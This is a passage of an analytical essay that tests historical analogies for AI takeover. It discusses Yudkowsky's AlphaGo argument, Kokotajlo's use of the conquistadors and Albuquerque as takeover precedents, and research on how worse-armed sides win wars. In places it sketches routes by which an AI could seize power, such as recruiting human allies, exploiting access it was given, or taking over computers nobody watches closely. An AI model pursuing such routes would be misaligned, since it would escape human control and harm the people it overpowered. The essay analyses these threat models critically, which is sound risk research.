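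These replies are mostly convincing. A mind needs some experience before it can act well, but this doesn't show that it needs a lot, or that collecting it takes decades. However, Yudkowsky doesn't show that the amount is small for the problems that would matter in a takeover.

Yudkowsky's best example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. Human players had accumulated knowledge of the game for centuries, and not even a genius could have rediscovered it all and then beaten a professional. AlphaGo Zero studied no human games, but after playing against itself for three days, it was far better than any person. He saw no strong reason why a more general AI couldn't overtake human knowledge of science in a similar way.

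*Limits to Learning*, an essay that builds on Henrich's work, gives a good reason to doubt that intelligence alone is enough. A program can generate any number of Go games and use the rules to determine who won. Nobody has a comparable simulator for taking over the world, so an AI would have to learn from real attempts, and people might notice the failures. The essay concludes that the supply of data limits every kind of mind, including artificial ones.

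AlphaGo Zero also relied on accumulated knowledge, but it built up its own very quickly by playing millions of games and keeping what worked. It shows that an AI can replace centuries of culture with its own experience where trials are quick and easy to run and the results are clear. Parts of mathematics and programming meet these conditions, but developing a new alloy or medicine usually doesn't, because someone has to run experiments.

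*Limits to Learning* is much less convincing when it claims that the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees is "small to none". It argues that humans are merely programmed to imitate, and that even a cat's brain could probably match GPT-4 at language if someone could adjust its connections directly. Nobody can test the claim about cats, but Ayumu's years of lessons are evidence against the claim about chimpanzees.

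Yudkowsky also questioned how well human culture pools brainpower. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves on an internet forum with four chess masters to guide them. Yudkowsky took this to show that human brains combine inefficiently because speech is so slow. However, Kasparov had studied chess since childhood and knew what generations of players had discovered, so we can't tell from the match how much of his win came from his outstanding mind and how much from that knowledge.

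### What an AI would inherit

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), the psychologist Tom Griffiths traces cumulative culture to the inability of human brains to copy their contents directly. Every child starts from the beginning, and people can share what they have learned only by explaining or demonstrating it, so they rely on language and teaching. AI systems needn't have this limitation, because one that has learned a task can pass it on exactly by copying its files.

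In Henrich's model, more accurate copying reduces *α*, the amount by which a typical copy falls short. If *α* drops to zero, the population needed to keep a skill drops below one, so a single isolated AI with good backups might never lose anything it had learned. Perfect copying wouldn't produce progress, though, because improvements in the model come from lucky variations. An AI would need to find improvements some other way.

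The culture view is a much weaker argument against AI takeover than it first appears, because an AI trained on human writing begins with much of what our ancestors discovered and can share whatever it adds. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) suggests that humans and AI systems on the internet may already be producing the material for an AI version of cumulative culture. If our power came from accumulating knowledge and passing it on, a machine that does both better than we do should worry us, even if it isn't much cleverer.

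People have never written down everything they know. A welder can feel when the metal is about to run, and someone who has read every book about bicycles will still fall off one at first. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) locates much of human intelligence in practices, institutions and objects as well as language. An AI outside those institutions wouldn't have the same sources of knowledge as people.

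Some practical knowledge is missing from books because the people who use it don't know they have it. Henrich describes cooks in the Americas who add wood ash to maize. The ash prevents a disease called pellagra by releasing niacin, a vitamin the body couldn't otherwise get from the maize. When researchers asked why they added it, the cooks said it was just their custom and wasn't necessary. An AI that read only those interviews would learn to leave out the ash. One that had also read modern chemistry could correct the mistake, but only because someone had already studied the problem.

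An AI could also learn practical skills by watching videos, questioning workers, or practising with a robot. Or it could persuade or pay people to use the skills they already had. These methods need time or access, and the people involved might refuse. An AI would have more patience than the stranded soldier in Poul Anderson's story, and probably a better memory, but like him it would need a forge to practise metalworking.

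### How to tell the two explanations apart

History lets us compare people with similar brains and different knowledge, such as the explorers and the Yandruwandha. Ape laboratories let us study animals with different brains from ours that have been taught a great deal. Neither can show us what a mind far better than ours would do with only our knowledge, which is the case that matters most for a takeover.

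AI researchers could produce something like it on a small scale by training several models of very different ability on the same collection of pre-1900 texts and seeing which later discoveries they made without new experiments. Relativity would be a good target. *Limits to Learning* argues that Einstein happened to be the person in whom existing ideas came together, including Maxwell's equations, Riemann's geometry and the results of the Michelson-Morley experiment. All of these were available by 1900. If only the most capable models found relativity, and found it quickly, this would suggest that capacity can do a lot with old knowledge. If they all got stuck until someone gave them newer results, knowledge would look like the tighter limit.

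The researchers could also do the reverse and give one model more and more information while keeping its ability the same. *Limits to Learning* asks whether you would rather have an IQ of 200 or immediate access to every research paper of the next fifty years. An experiment could measure which would help more, at least for problems that a model can solve on paper.

Researchers could test whether intelligence makes up for a lack of practical skill by having a strong model and a weaker one direct equally inexperienced people in a workshop. Both teams would try to make something difficult, such as a working lens, with the same books, tools and maximum number of attempts. If the strong model's team needed far fewer attempts, the model's intelligence would be making up for skills that nobody had written down, whereas a similar number of failures on both teams would mean that it wasn't.

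## How did small Spanish and Portuguese forces conquer so much?

Experiments like these could measure how well a mind solves problems, but not whether it could take over a country. People who expect an AI takeover often look for evidence on that question in the early sixteenth century, when a few hundred Spaniards at a time attacked the two largest empires in the Americas and brought down both. In the same period, the Portuguese seized ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand soldiers.

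Daniel Kokotajlo brought these conquests into the debate with *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), written for the research group AI Impacts. He was answering the idea that an AI starting in a laboratory with few resources would need godlike powers to become stronger than everyone else combined. The conquerors also started with very little compared with their opponents, knew little about the places they invaded, and often fought each other. He thought their technology and cunning were better than their opponents', but not much better. If that was enough, an AI might need only somewhat better software and judgement, rather than swarms of self-replicating nanobots.

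Kokotajlo isn't a historian, and he took his account from Wikipedia. In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since been reading history books and hadn't changed his mind. His outline of events is mostly right, but historians would correct some details that matter to the argument.

### Cortés in Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in the spring of 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He was disobeying the governor of Cuba, and he disabled his ships so that his men couldn't retreat. The Aztec Empire was an alliance of three cities, led by Tenochtitlan, that collected tribute from much of Mexico. Tenochtitlan stood on an island in a lake, and *The Aztec Empire*, an article by Matt Gardiner in a student history journal, cites estimates of 150,000 to 200,000 people for the city.

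On his way there, Cortés entered Tlaxcala, about 100 kilometres east of the Aztec capital. In the first clash, a small party of Tlaxcalans wounded two Spaniards and three horses and killed two other horses, according to HistoryNet. After more fighting, the two sides became allies, which gave Cortés the support of an army with a long-standing reason to fight the Aztecs. Kokotajlo describes Tlaxcala as a city considering rebellion against the Aztecs, but the Aztecs had never conquered it, despite major battles in 1503, 1506 and 1517.

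Moctezuma, the Aztec ruler, received Cortés in Tenochtitlan in November, and Cortés soon took him hostage. In 1520 a second Spanish force, about twice the size of the first, landed with orders to arrest Cortés. He defeated it in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors. Meanwhile, the men he had left in the capital massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city's people rose against them. Moctezuma died, and the Spaniards fought their way out at night with heavy losses. According to Noticonquista (2021), a history site at Mexico's national university, the conquistadors admitted in their own accounts that they would have faced disaster without their native allies, especially the Tlaxcalans.

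Cortés returned to besiege Tenochtitlan in May 1521. New World Encyclopedia's *Battle of Tenochtitlan* puts his force at 900 to 1,300 infantry, 86 to 96 cavalry, 16 guns and 80,000 native allies, against 100,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. He also had 13 small warships, which a Spanish shipwright had built for use on the lake. The city held out for eleven weeks.

If there were 80,000 indigenous warriors, they made up 98.3 per cent of the besieging army using the highest figure for the Spaniards (1,396), and 98.8 per cent using the lowest. Noticonquista warns that we may never know the true numbers, but even a large error would make little difference. The indigenous share would still be about 94 per cent with only 20,000 warriors, and over 99 per cent with 200,000, the top of Kokotajlo's range.

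### Pizarro in Peru

Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. An epidemic had recently killed the emperor, and two of his sons had fought a civil war over the succession. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet Pizarro in the town of Cajamarca because the Spaniards claimed to come in peace. He left his army outside and brought thousands of attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards attacked with guns, horses and swords, killed a great many of them, and captured Atahualpa.

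Pizarro stayed alive for months by giving orders through his prisoner, Atahualpa, whose followers feared for his life. Pizarro collected an enormous ransom, executed Atahualpa anyway, and then took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of Incas from the losing side of the civil war and of peoples who resented Inca rule. He ruled through a new emperor, Manco Inca, who escaped in 1536 and led a rebellion. Manco's forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake Cuzco.

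The Spaniards later fought a civil war of their own, and the last Inca stronghold fell in 1572. The original 168 Spaniards had captured the emperor in an afternoon, but gaining control of Peru took 40 years and many more men.

### Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean

Afonso de Albuquerque, who governed Portugal's possessions in Asia from 1509 to 1515, wanted ports from which to control trade, not a whole empire. He was usually outnumbered, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons. But the Portuguese had formidable ships. The largest, the *Frol de la Mar*, weighed 400 tons and carried 40 cannons, according to a passage from Roger Crowley's *Conquerors* quoted in Far Outliers' *Loss of Portugal's Flagship, 1512*.

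*Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century* (Roger Lee de Jesus, 2021) lists Albuquerque's main conquests as Goa in 1510, Melaka in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515. A local sea captain, Timoji, urged him to attack Goa and brought men to help. In 1513 Albuquerque failed to take Aden, which guards the entrance to the Red Sea. Kokotajlo therefore overstates Albuquerque's success when he says the plan was complete by 1513.

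Chroniclers also exaggerated some of the stories of tiny forces beating huge ones. In 1504, before Albuquerque became governor, a Portuguese garrison defended the Indian port of Cochin. Some chroniclers describe 100 Portuguese holding off 80,000 men, or 800 to one. De Jesus's more critical estimate is about 130 Portuguese against at most 5,000 men, or 38 to one, without counting Cochin's small army, which was on the Portuguese side.

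Historians usually explain the three campaigns by some combination of the following.

| | Cortés | Pizarro | Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage in weapons | Steel, horses, guns and lake ships | Steel, horses and guns | Ships and naval guns, but much less on land |
| Epidemic | Began partway through | Came before he arrived | Not an important cause |
| Divided opponents | Hostile neighbours and unhappy subjects | Civil war and unhappy subjects | Many rival states |
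| Captured ruler | Yes | Yes | No |
| What he took | An empire | An empire | Ports |

### Steel, horses and ships

The Aztecs and Incas had no steel, no horses and no guns. Guns were probably the least important of the three. In his talk, Kokotajlo says the guns took two minutes to reload and that the Spaniards mostly fought with swords. De Jesus quotes the military historian John Guilmartin as saying that "the Spanish could probably have overthrown the Incas without gunpowder." Horses and steel mattered more, especially on open ground. Both had been in use for thousands of years, so an army from ancient Rome would have had much the same advantages if it could have crossed the Atlantic.

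Even with these weapons, the Spaniards were vulnerable. Many of them swapped their metal armour for the Aztecs' padded cloth, which was more comfortable and almost as good. New World Encyclopedia puts Spanish casualties in the siege at 450 to 860, roughly a third or more of the Spaniards there.

The ships on the lake may have mattered more than any hand weapon. Tenochtitlan depended on imported food, and the lake water wasn't fit to drink. Gardiner points out that the city would starve if it lost control of the lake and the causeways to the shore. Thirteen warships could help cut off the city in a way that another thousand swordsmen could not.

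Still, better weapons clearly weren't enough by themselves. Cortés already had steel, horses, guns and more than a thousand Spaniards when the Mexica drove him out of Tenochtitlan in the summer of 1520. He won a year later with a Spanish force of about the same size, but by then he had ships and far more allies, and smallpox had struck the city.

Kokotajlo tries to separate technology from skill by imagining that Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it expertly, and left. Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, although they would have known it much better than Cortés did. He concludes that the Spaniards must also have had better strategy and diplomacy.

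That doesn't quite follow, because the 500 warriors also couldn't have claimed to represent a powerful king across the sea, and no ships would have come to reinforce them. If they had been Tlaxcalans, with tens of thousands of their own people behind them, they might well have taken Tenochtitlan.

### How much did disease do?

The most common objection to Kokotajlo's argument is that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Smallpox and other illnesses from Europe and Africa killed a huge share of the people of the Americas, who had no immunity to them. If so, the conquests are precedents for what a pandemic could do, rather than for a small group winning through cleverness.

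The objection is strongest for Peru, where the epidemic that killed the emperor led to the civil war that gave Pizarro an opening. It is weaker for Mexico, because smallpox seems to have arrived with the force sent to arrest Cortés, after he had already entered the capital and seized its ruler, Moctezuma. The disease then killed people on both sides, including many of Cortés's allies. But it also killed Moctezuma's successor within a few months and weakened the crowded capital just before the siege.

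An epidemic that kills half an empire's people can weaken it by far more than half if the dead include the emperor, his heir and the generals, and the survivors can't agree on whom to obey. Against an empire at half strength, 168 Spanish soldiers in Peru would still have faced hopeless odds, and something else would have to explain why they won. But they didn't need to fight everyone there if most people were waiting to see who was in charge.

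Kokotajlo accepts that disease probably helped the Spaniards in the Americas, mainly by causing chaos they could exploit. His main reply is that disease doesn't explain the success of Albuquerque, whose opponents around the Indian Ocean were not dying in an epidemic. A small force with a moderate advantage could therefore succeed without an epidemic.

This reply supports his case less than he wants, because Albuquerque took ports rather than empires. For centuries after him, Europeans in Asia and Africa mostly stayed close to the coast, while the Spaniards quickly took control of large territories in the Americas. The regions differed in other ways, but we would expect this pattern if disease had a large effect on how much the invaders could take and keep. Disease may have mattered most after the battles, when the Spaniards imposed their rule on their former allies as well as their enemies.

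### Enemies and unhappy subjects

The Aztecs were themselves recent conquerors, and World History Encyclopedia says that many of the cities they had subdued were only too willing to join the Spaniards. Gardiner explains that the empire was so vulnerable to this because most people in the region identified with their own city-state. The Aztecs usually left local rulers in place, demanded tribute, and relied on the threat of a crushing attack to keep them obedient. This took far fewer resources than stationing soldiers everywhere, but it worked only as long as everyone believed the Aztecs would win.

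Spanish weapons helped to destroy that belief. Each city that changed sides made it safer for the next to do the same. The Tlaxcalans couldn't have brought this about alone, because the Aztecs greatly outnumbered them. The Spaniards couldn't have done it alone either, so it isn't clear which of the two allies "really" won the war.

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall attacks the idea that a handful of exceptional Spaniards conquered the Americas (discussed by the archaeologist David Carballo in a 2021 essay for Oxford University Press). He argues that this story leaves out the native warriors and Africans who fought beside the Spaniards, and treats the conquest as complete long before it was. Conquistadors had reason to exaggerate their own part, because they were writing to a king who could reward them.

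Restall attributes the invaders' success to disease, divisions among native peoples, and steel weapons. His criticism also makes that success less puzzling. Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had, as Kokotajlo notes, but by the final siege the two sides were probably of roughly similar size.

### Experience and captured rulers

Kokotajlo thinks the invaders' cunning came mainly from experience. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and parts of the Caribbean, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés's conquest of Mexico, which the Incas knew nothing about. The Portuguese had spent decades raiding and building forts along the African coast. Albuquerque also had veterans of the wars in Italy, who taught his men to fight in disciplined formations of pikes and guns.

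Restall's work partly supports this. He argues that Cortés followed a routine that earlier Spaniards worked out in the Caribbean: find an interpreter, recruit local allies, make a display of violence, and capture a ruler. A merely competent man could follow it. Cortés also depended on Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke both Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, and Maya. Without her and a Spaniard who knew Maya, he could hardly have negotiated with anyone.

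All of this is knowledge rather than intelligence. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might give an AI the same benefit that experience gave the conquerors. That is possible, but the conquests aren't evidence for it. An AI could also read about the conquests, but so could the people trying to stop it.

Capturing a ruler worked best in Peru, where Atahualpa's commanders kept obeying him after the Spaniards captured him. It worked less well in Mexico, where the Aztecs eventually chose a new ruler and fought on. Restall doubts that Cortés controlled Moctezuma for most of the time he claimed to. The tactic also depends on there being a ruler whom many people obey. The Maya of Yucatán had no single emperor to capture, and their last independent kingdom survived until 1697.

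Kokotajlo denies that he picked only successes, arguing that the conquerors had few failures and that the Americas had no other empires of that size. But there were plenty of smaller disasters. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force that Cortés defeated in 1520, later took about 300 men into Florida, and only four of them are known to have survived. They found no empire to divide or emperor to seize. Among invaders with similar weapons and backgrounds, the result depended heavily on whom they met.

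### Were the Portuguese stronger at all?

J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans had no general military superiority over Asian and African powers before the late eighteenth century. He thinks they gained control of the sea largely because the great land empires cared little about it. They survived on land by deferring to powerful rulers. He gives more weight to disease and local allies in explaining the conquests in the Americas. His earlier article, *Myths of military revolution* (2018), adds that the new ways of fighting that supposedly made Europe dominant were missing from its expeditions overseas.

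Others give much more credit to Portuguese arms. The Diplomat's *How Portugal Forged an Empire in Asia* (2019) ranks military power as the most important cause, especially naval guns, good ships, and the deliberate use of terror.

De Jesus's evidence suggests that both are partly right. The Portuguese had a real advantage at sea. Their ships could withstand the recoil of heavy guns, while some Asian ships didn't have iron nails. In 1509 they beat an Egyptian fleet off the Indian port of Diu. Some of their victories on land also came from European tactics, which counts against Sharman. But their advantage on land was small and soon disappeared. A Chinese fleet defeated them in 1522, and the Chinese copied the guns they captured. A Portuguese official reported that by 1546 rulers around Cochin had more than 130 smuggled cannons bearing the Portuguese coat of arms. The Mapuche of Chile similarly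 caught up with the Spaniards by learning to fight on horseback.

When the Portuguese governor João de Castro faced the Sultan of Gujarat in 1547, both commanders knew that the Portuguese were dangerous only near the water. Castro landed near Broach, in north-western India, with about 1,800 men and advanced on the sultan, who had about 5,000, with cavalry, cannons and elephants. The sultan's army retreated to draw the Portuguese away from their boats. Castro saw the trap and went back to the shore, where the sultan declined to attack him.

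If Sharman is right, Kokotajlo can say that an even smaller advantage was enough, but it was enough to take things that powerful states didn't much want. An AI might similarly take over computers that nobody is watching closely. Armies and power grids would be harder to take over because governments care about them. De Jesus also thinks that comparing the Portuguese in Asia with Cortés and Pizarro is of little value because their circumstances were so different, which makes it harder to treat all three as examples of one pattern.

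### Winning with other people's armies

None of these campaigns was a victory of intelligence over technology. The invaders had better weapons, at least where they won most decisively, and there is no evidence that they were any better at learning or inventing. We can't infer such an advantage from their victories or their opponents' mistakes. Moctezuma, for example, didn't know who the strangers were, how many more would come or what they wanted. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, a post by a writer with no special expertise, points out that even with centuries of hindsight it is very hard to say what he should have done.

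The conquests are better evidence that a small force can win by using the other side's people and resources. In his talk, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which the conqueror persuades people to obey him, partly by winning battles and partly by becoming the leader everyone expects everyone else to follow. Each victory brings him allies for the next, so he doesn't have to defeat all his rivals at once.

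Suppose a leader starts with 500 followers and each victory doubles their number. After eight victories he has 128,000, and he needs only three or four more to multiply that tenfold. But if he loses more followers in each battle than he gains, he soon has none. A modest early advantage can therefore decide whether he ends up with an empire or with nothing, and we can infer little about the size of that advantage from the size of the empire.

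Cortés's use of local allies is a serious problem for the view that an AI would have to be stronger than all of humanity from the start to take over. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which humans with AI advisers defeat other humans, and the advisers end up in control. An AI in that position would have access to armies and factories, much as Cortés had access to Tlaxcalan warriors. The comparison doesn't show how easily an AI could recruit people, who would know far more about it than the Tlaxcalans knew about Spain.

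The Spaniards' equipment also needed much less support than a modern army's. Their swords lasted for years, their horses ate local grass and had foals, and the men could live on maize. After the siege, Cortés's men fetched sulphur for gunpowder from a volcano. An AI's helpers would have to keep a much more complicated system running.

The Spaniards rewarded the Tlaxcalans for their help by exempting them from some tribute and letting them carry weapons, which few other native peoples could do. But the Spaniards broke many of their promises to their allies and took control of the whole region. By then the Aztec army that might have stopped them was gone, and ships kept bringing more Spaniards. The Tlaxcalans had judged correctly that the newcomers could help them defeat Tenochtitlan, but they had no way to know how many would follow.

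## When has the worse-armed side won?

The Spaniards didn't win everywhere, despite their advantages. In December 1553 Pedro de Valdivia, the governor of Chile, rode to a fort at Tucapel with about 50 horsemen and some native auxiliaries. The Mapuche, who had no steel, guns or horses when the Spaniards first arrived, killed him and every Spaniard with him.

Victories like this seem to show that the side with worse tools can win. But winning a battle is not the same as domination, so it matters how each side won and what it held a few years later. The force figures below are rough, especially for the earlier cases.

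| Victory | Forces | How the worse-armed side won | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tucapel, 1553 | Thousands of Mapuche against about 50 Spaniards and their auxiliaries | It learned the enemy's methods | Independence until the 1880s |
| Gate Pā, 1864 | About 230 Māori against 1,700 British | It made the enemy's artillery useless | Defeat within two months |
| Isandlwana, 1879 | About 20,000 Zulus against 1,800 British and allied troops | Numbers and surprise | Defeat within six months |
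| Adwa, 1896 | About 100,000 Ethiopians against 17,000 Italian and Eritrean troops | It bought modern weapons | Independence until 1936 |
| Vietnam, 1965–73 | North Vietnamese and southern guerrillas against up to 500,000 Americans and their allies | It outlasted the enemy | American withdrawal |
| Afghanistan, 2001–21 | Tens of thousands of Taliban against up to 100,000 Americans and their allies | It outlasted the enemy | American withdrawal |

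### Learning from a captor

Lautaro, who led the Mapuche at Tucapel, had spent part of his youth as a Spanish captive, and chroniclers say he looked after Valdivia's horses. He learned to ride and saw that horses were ordinary animals that got tired and were much less useful on steep or marshy ground. After escaping, he taught this to his people.

At Tucapel, the Mapuche leader Lautaro divided his men into groups. One group fought for a while and then fell back to ground where horses couldn't easily follow, and a fresh group took its place. The Spaniards had nobody to relieve them. Their horses were soon exhausted, which made the riders easy to surround.

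Lautaro's men fought mainly on foot, so he had taken knowledge from the Spaniards rather than tools. The Mapuche later captured and bred horses, became excellent riders, and by the early 1600s had driven the Spaniards out of their towns south of the Biobío River.

Lautaro's story is probably the best historical example of a weaker side turning access into power. Valdivia let Lautaro, a captive, near his horses because he was useful as a groom, and critics of LeCun expect people to give AI systems access for the same reason. But Lautaro never came close to dominating the Spaniards. They killed him in 1557 during his campaign towards Santiago, and the Mapuche never took the city.

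### Making the guns useless

At Gate Pā, near Tauranga in New Zealand, the British brought some of the heaviest artillery of the New Zealand wars against a small Māori fort. The defenders had muskets and shotguns but nothing to match the cannons, so they dug trenches and covered shelters deep enough to survive a bombardment.

The British fired on the Māori defences for most of 29 April 1864, then sent about 300 men through a gap in them, expecting to find few people alive. Firing at close range from trenches that the attackers could hardly see, the defenders killed or wounded more than 100 British soldiers and sailors. The Māori slipped away that night.

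Well-designed earthworks had cancelled the advantage of an industrial country's guns for a day, but they worked only once they were built. On 21 June, at Te Ranga, the British found many of the same people digging a new position and attacked before they could finish. The British killed more than 100 of them, including Rawiri Puhirake, who had commanded at Gate Pā. The government then confiscated a large area of land.

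### Surprising a careless army

The Zulus at Isandlwana had spears, shields and some old guns, while most of the British infantry had modern breech-loading rifles. Lord Chelmsford, the British commander, had left the camp unfortified and taken about half his force to look for the Zulu army, which was hidden in a valley a few miles from the camp. On 22 January 1879 the Zulus surrounded the camp and killed more than 1,300 people, though at least 1,000 Zulus probably died.

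Chelmsford's mistakes were easy to correct. That same night about 150 men at the nearby post of Rorke's Drift held off several thousand Zulus from behind walls of grain bags and biscuit boxes. London sent reinforcements, and on 4 July Chelmsford met the main Zulu army again at Ulundi. This time he formed about 5,000 men into a square, with artillery and Gatling guns. The battle lasted less than an hour, and about a dozen of his men died. The British captured the Zulu king in August and divided his kingdom among 13 chiefs.

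*Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) cites Mao Zedong's explanation for defeats like Ulundi, which is that people with inferior weapons always lose if they fight modern armies on those armies' terms. The Zulus chose the terms at Isandlwana, but by the battle of Ulundi in July, the British knew what to expect and could replace their losses much more easily than the Zulus could.

### Buying the same weapons

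Ethiopia's emperor, Menelik II, spent years buying rifles and artillery from European suppliers, including Italy. When the Italians advanced on him near Adwa on 1 March 1896, most of his soldiers had guns, and his army outnumbered the Italian force by about six to one. The Italian columns lost touch with each other during a night march over ground they had mapped badly, and the Ethiopians defeated them separately. That October Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence, though it kept its colony in Eritrea.

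Adwa is a weak example of a worse-armed side winning, because Menelik had closed most of the gap in weapons before the battle. It better shows how quickly a country can arm itself when others are willing to sell. But Ethiopia couldn't manufacture modern weapons in quantity, and it fell behind again. Italy returned in 1935 with aircraft, tanks and poison gas, took the capital the next May, and occupied the country until 1941.

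### Outlasting a stronger enemy

France ruled Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of only 15,000. After 1946 the Vietnamese fought a guerrilla war, and by 1954 France had nearly 200,000 soldiers there and still had to give up. The United States later sent half a million and also withdrew. In "Why Big Nations Lose Wars" (1975), Andrew Mack tried to explain how countries could lose such wars without being defeated militarily.

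He argued that the two sides were fighting for different stakes. The Vietnamese faced occupation, so for them the war was "total". They could not invade France or the United States, so those two powers could lose without risking their own survival. For the two powers the war was "limited", and their governments had to weigh its expense and casualties against everything else their people wanted.

Political support at home affects how many soldiers the stronger side can use. At the peak of the ground war, American troops in Vietnam made up less than 0.25 per cent of the US population. Only 3 per cent of French forces in Indochina fought at Dien Bien Phu, the battle that ended French resistance in 1954. Both countries could have sent more people, but their voters and politicians were no longer willing to.

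If the stronger army spreads out to control territory, guerrillas can attack its small units, but if it gathers its forces, it leaves other places unguarded. It can solve this by sending more troops, but that makes the war less popular at home. The guerrillas only need to survive and keep inflicting losses. In 1968 the Vietnamese communists suffered heavy losses in the Tet offensive, a wave of surprise attacks across the South, yet Mack considers it a major strategic defeat for the United States. President Johnson decided not to run again, and the government refused its generals another 200,000 men.

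The worse-armed side also won in Algeria. French troops destroyed the rebel network in Algiers in 1957, partly by using torture, and the rebels never regained the military initiative. But the torture helped turn French opinion against the war, and Algeria became independent in 1962.

Mack wrote before both modern wars in Afghanistan, but his explanation fits them. The Soviet Union left in 1989 after nearly ten years, and the United States left in 2021 after almost twenty. Neither risked being occupied by Afghans. The Taliban could hide in Pakistan when they needed to, but had nowhere else to go if they lost.

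Besides resolve, the winners had foreign suppliers. The Soviet Union and China supplied North Vietnam with weapons, including the anti-aircraft missiles and radar it used against American bombers. The United States armed the Afghans who fought the Soviets. Both were worse armed than their opponents, but their weapons came from factories that their opponents couldn't bomb without starting a much larger war.

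### How often the weaker side wins

The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft thought Mack's argument left too much unexplained. Powerful countries sometimes care a great deal about small wars, as Britain did about South Africa in 1899. The argument also doesn't explain why some weak opponents lose within weeks, or why weak opponents in general have won more often over time.

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, tested another explanation on nearly 200 wars since 1800. He scored each side by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's score because powerful countries usually have other commitments. He counted a war as asymmetric if the stronger side's score was still at least five times the weaker side's. In 1965, for example, the United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million in its armed forces, while North Vietnam had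 19 million and 256,000. With the American score halved, the ratio is about 50 to 1.

He then sorted strategies into two approaches. A *direct* approach tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces or stop them from taking territory. An *indirect* approach tries to destroy the enemy's will to fight. For a weak side this usually means guerrilla war, and for a strong side it means what he calls barbarism, such as deliberately attacking civilians.

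He argues that when both sides use the same approach, nothing offsets the stronger side's advantage, so it usually wins quickly. When they use opposite approaches, the weaker side can avoid the stronger side's main force. The war then drags on, and Mack's political pressure has time to build. A strong side may also change its approach. Russia struggled for years against fighters in the forests of Chechnya, then cut down thousands of trees to bring up heavy artillery.

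The results partly support him. The stronger side won 76 per cent of wars in which both sides used the same approach, but the weaker side won 63 per cent of wars in which the two sides used opposite approaches. These wars lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 for the others.

The weaker side has also won more often over time. Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book of the same title gives the weaker side's share of victories in each period, and the earlier article gives the share of wars with opposite approaches.

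| Period | Won by the weaker side | Fought with opposite approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| 1850–99 | 20.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–49 | 34.9% | 16.1% |
| 1950–99 (second column to 1998) | 51.2% | 22.2% |

Over the whole period, the weaker side won 28.5 per cent of 200 wars. That is a lot for a side facing such odds.

The weaker side's share of victories and the share of wars fought with opposite approaches both rose, but the second increase can't explain much of the first. If the weaker side had won 24 per cent of same-approach wars and 63 per cent of opposite-approach wars in every period, the growth in opposite approaches would have raised its overall share of victories from about 26 per cent to 33 per cent. The actual increase was from 12 per cent to 51 per cent. Something else must have contributed, perhaps the spread of nationalism or of modern weapons.

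### What the numbers leave out

Arreguín-Toft's measure of power doesn't include technology, which is its biggest problem for this question. A "weak" side in his data has fewer people and soldiers, but may have much better weapons. He counts the Second Opium War as a defeat for the stronger side, although Britain and France beat China with superior arms. He does the same with the Six-Day War of 1967, which Israel won largely by destroying its enemies' aircraft on the ground. So the 28.5 per cent isn't the share of wars won by the worse-armed side.

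The finding about opposite approaches also depends on few cases. The article lists only 22 wars in which the two sides used opposite approaches, and the weaker side won 14 of them. If three of those wins had been losses, each side would have won 11. On the same list, the weaker side won at least 35 wars in which both sides used the same approach, including Adwa. Choosing the opposite approach may improve a weaker side's chances, but most of the weaker sides that won didn't do it.

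Some of Arreguín-Toft's codings are questionable. He counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side, which makes the weaker side look more successful. He says in a note that he coded Vietnam as a war of opposite approaches, but he lists it as a war of the same approach. He could reasonably argue for either, since the Americans and North Vietnamese fought four kinds of campaign at once, and in his view each side lost two of them.

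Results can also change after the count ends. According to the publisher's description of the 2005 book, the United States won its war in Afghanistan within a few months in 2002. The book's totals imply that it also counts Iraq in 2003 as a victory for the stronger side. The list counts Chechnya's war of 1994–96 as a win for the weaker side, but Russia returned in 1999 and took control.

In his 2007 review of the book, Mark Souva objects that nobody chooses a strategy at random. Terrain, technology, leaders and the type of government all affect the choice, and they may also affect the result. A people with mountains to hide in and a friendly country across the border will often choose guerrilla war, but might have done well with another strategy. Souva also thinks Arreguín-Toft can't rule out the spread of weapons as a cause, because weak sides could buy arms privately without help from any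 government. Because the book reports results only as totals for matched and mismatched strategies, readers can't tell how often guerrilla war fails.

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, avoid some of these problems. They object that Arreguín-Toft's list mixes four types of conflict, and study only guerrilla wars against governments, 286 of them between 1800 and 2005. Great powers won nearly 81 per cent of these before the First World War and 40 per cent afterwards. (The other 60 per cent includes draws, where the government made some concessions.)

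They argue that better equipment made armies worse at this kind of war. Nineteenth-century soldiers took most of their food from local people, often brutally, and learned who was who in the process. Mechanised armies get their fuel and spare parts from home and spend more time inside vehicles. They know less about the villages they patrol, so they find it harder to tell guerrillas from everyone else. Punishing the wrong people then creates more guerrillas.

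The data fit this explanation, since armies with more vehicles per soldier were more likely to lose. Governments were also more likely to lose when outsiders helped the rebels or when the government's army was a foreign occupier. But much else changed around the time armies mechanised, so it's hard to be sure how much the vehicles mattered.

Foreign armies still win many of these wars. Enterline and Magagnoli's *Counterinsurgency Wars do succeed* covers a smaller set of 66 campaigns by foreign powers against insurgents, and counts military success in 72 per cent of those before 1946 and 48 per cent of those since.

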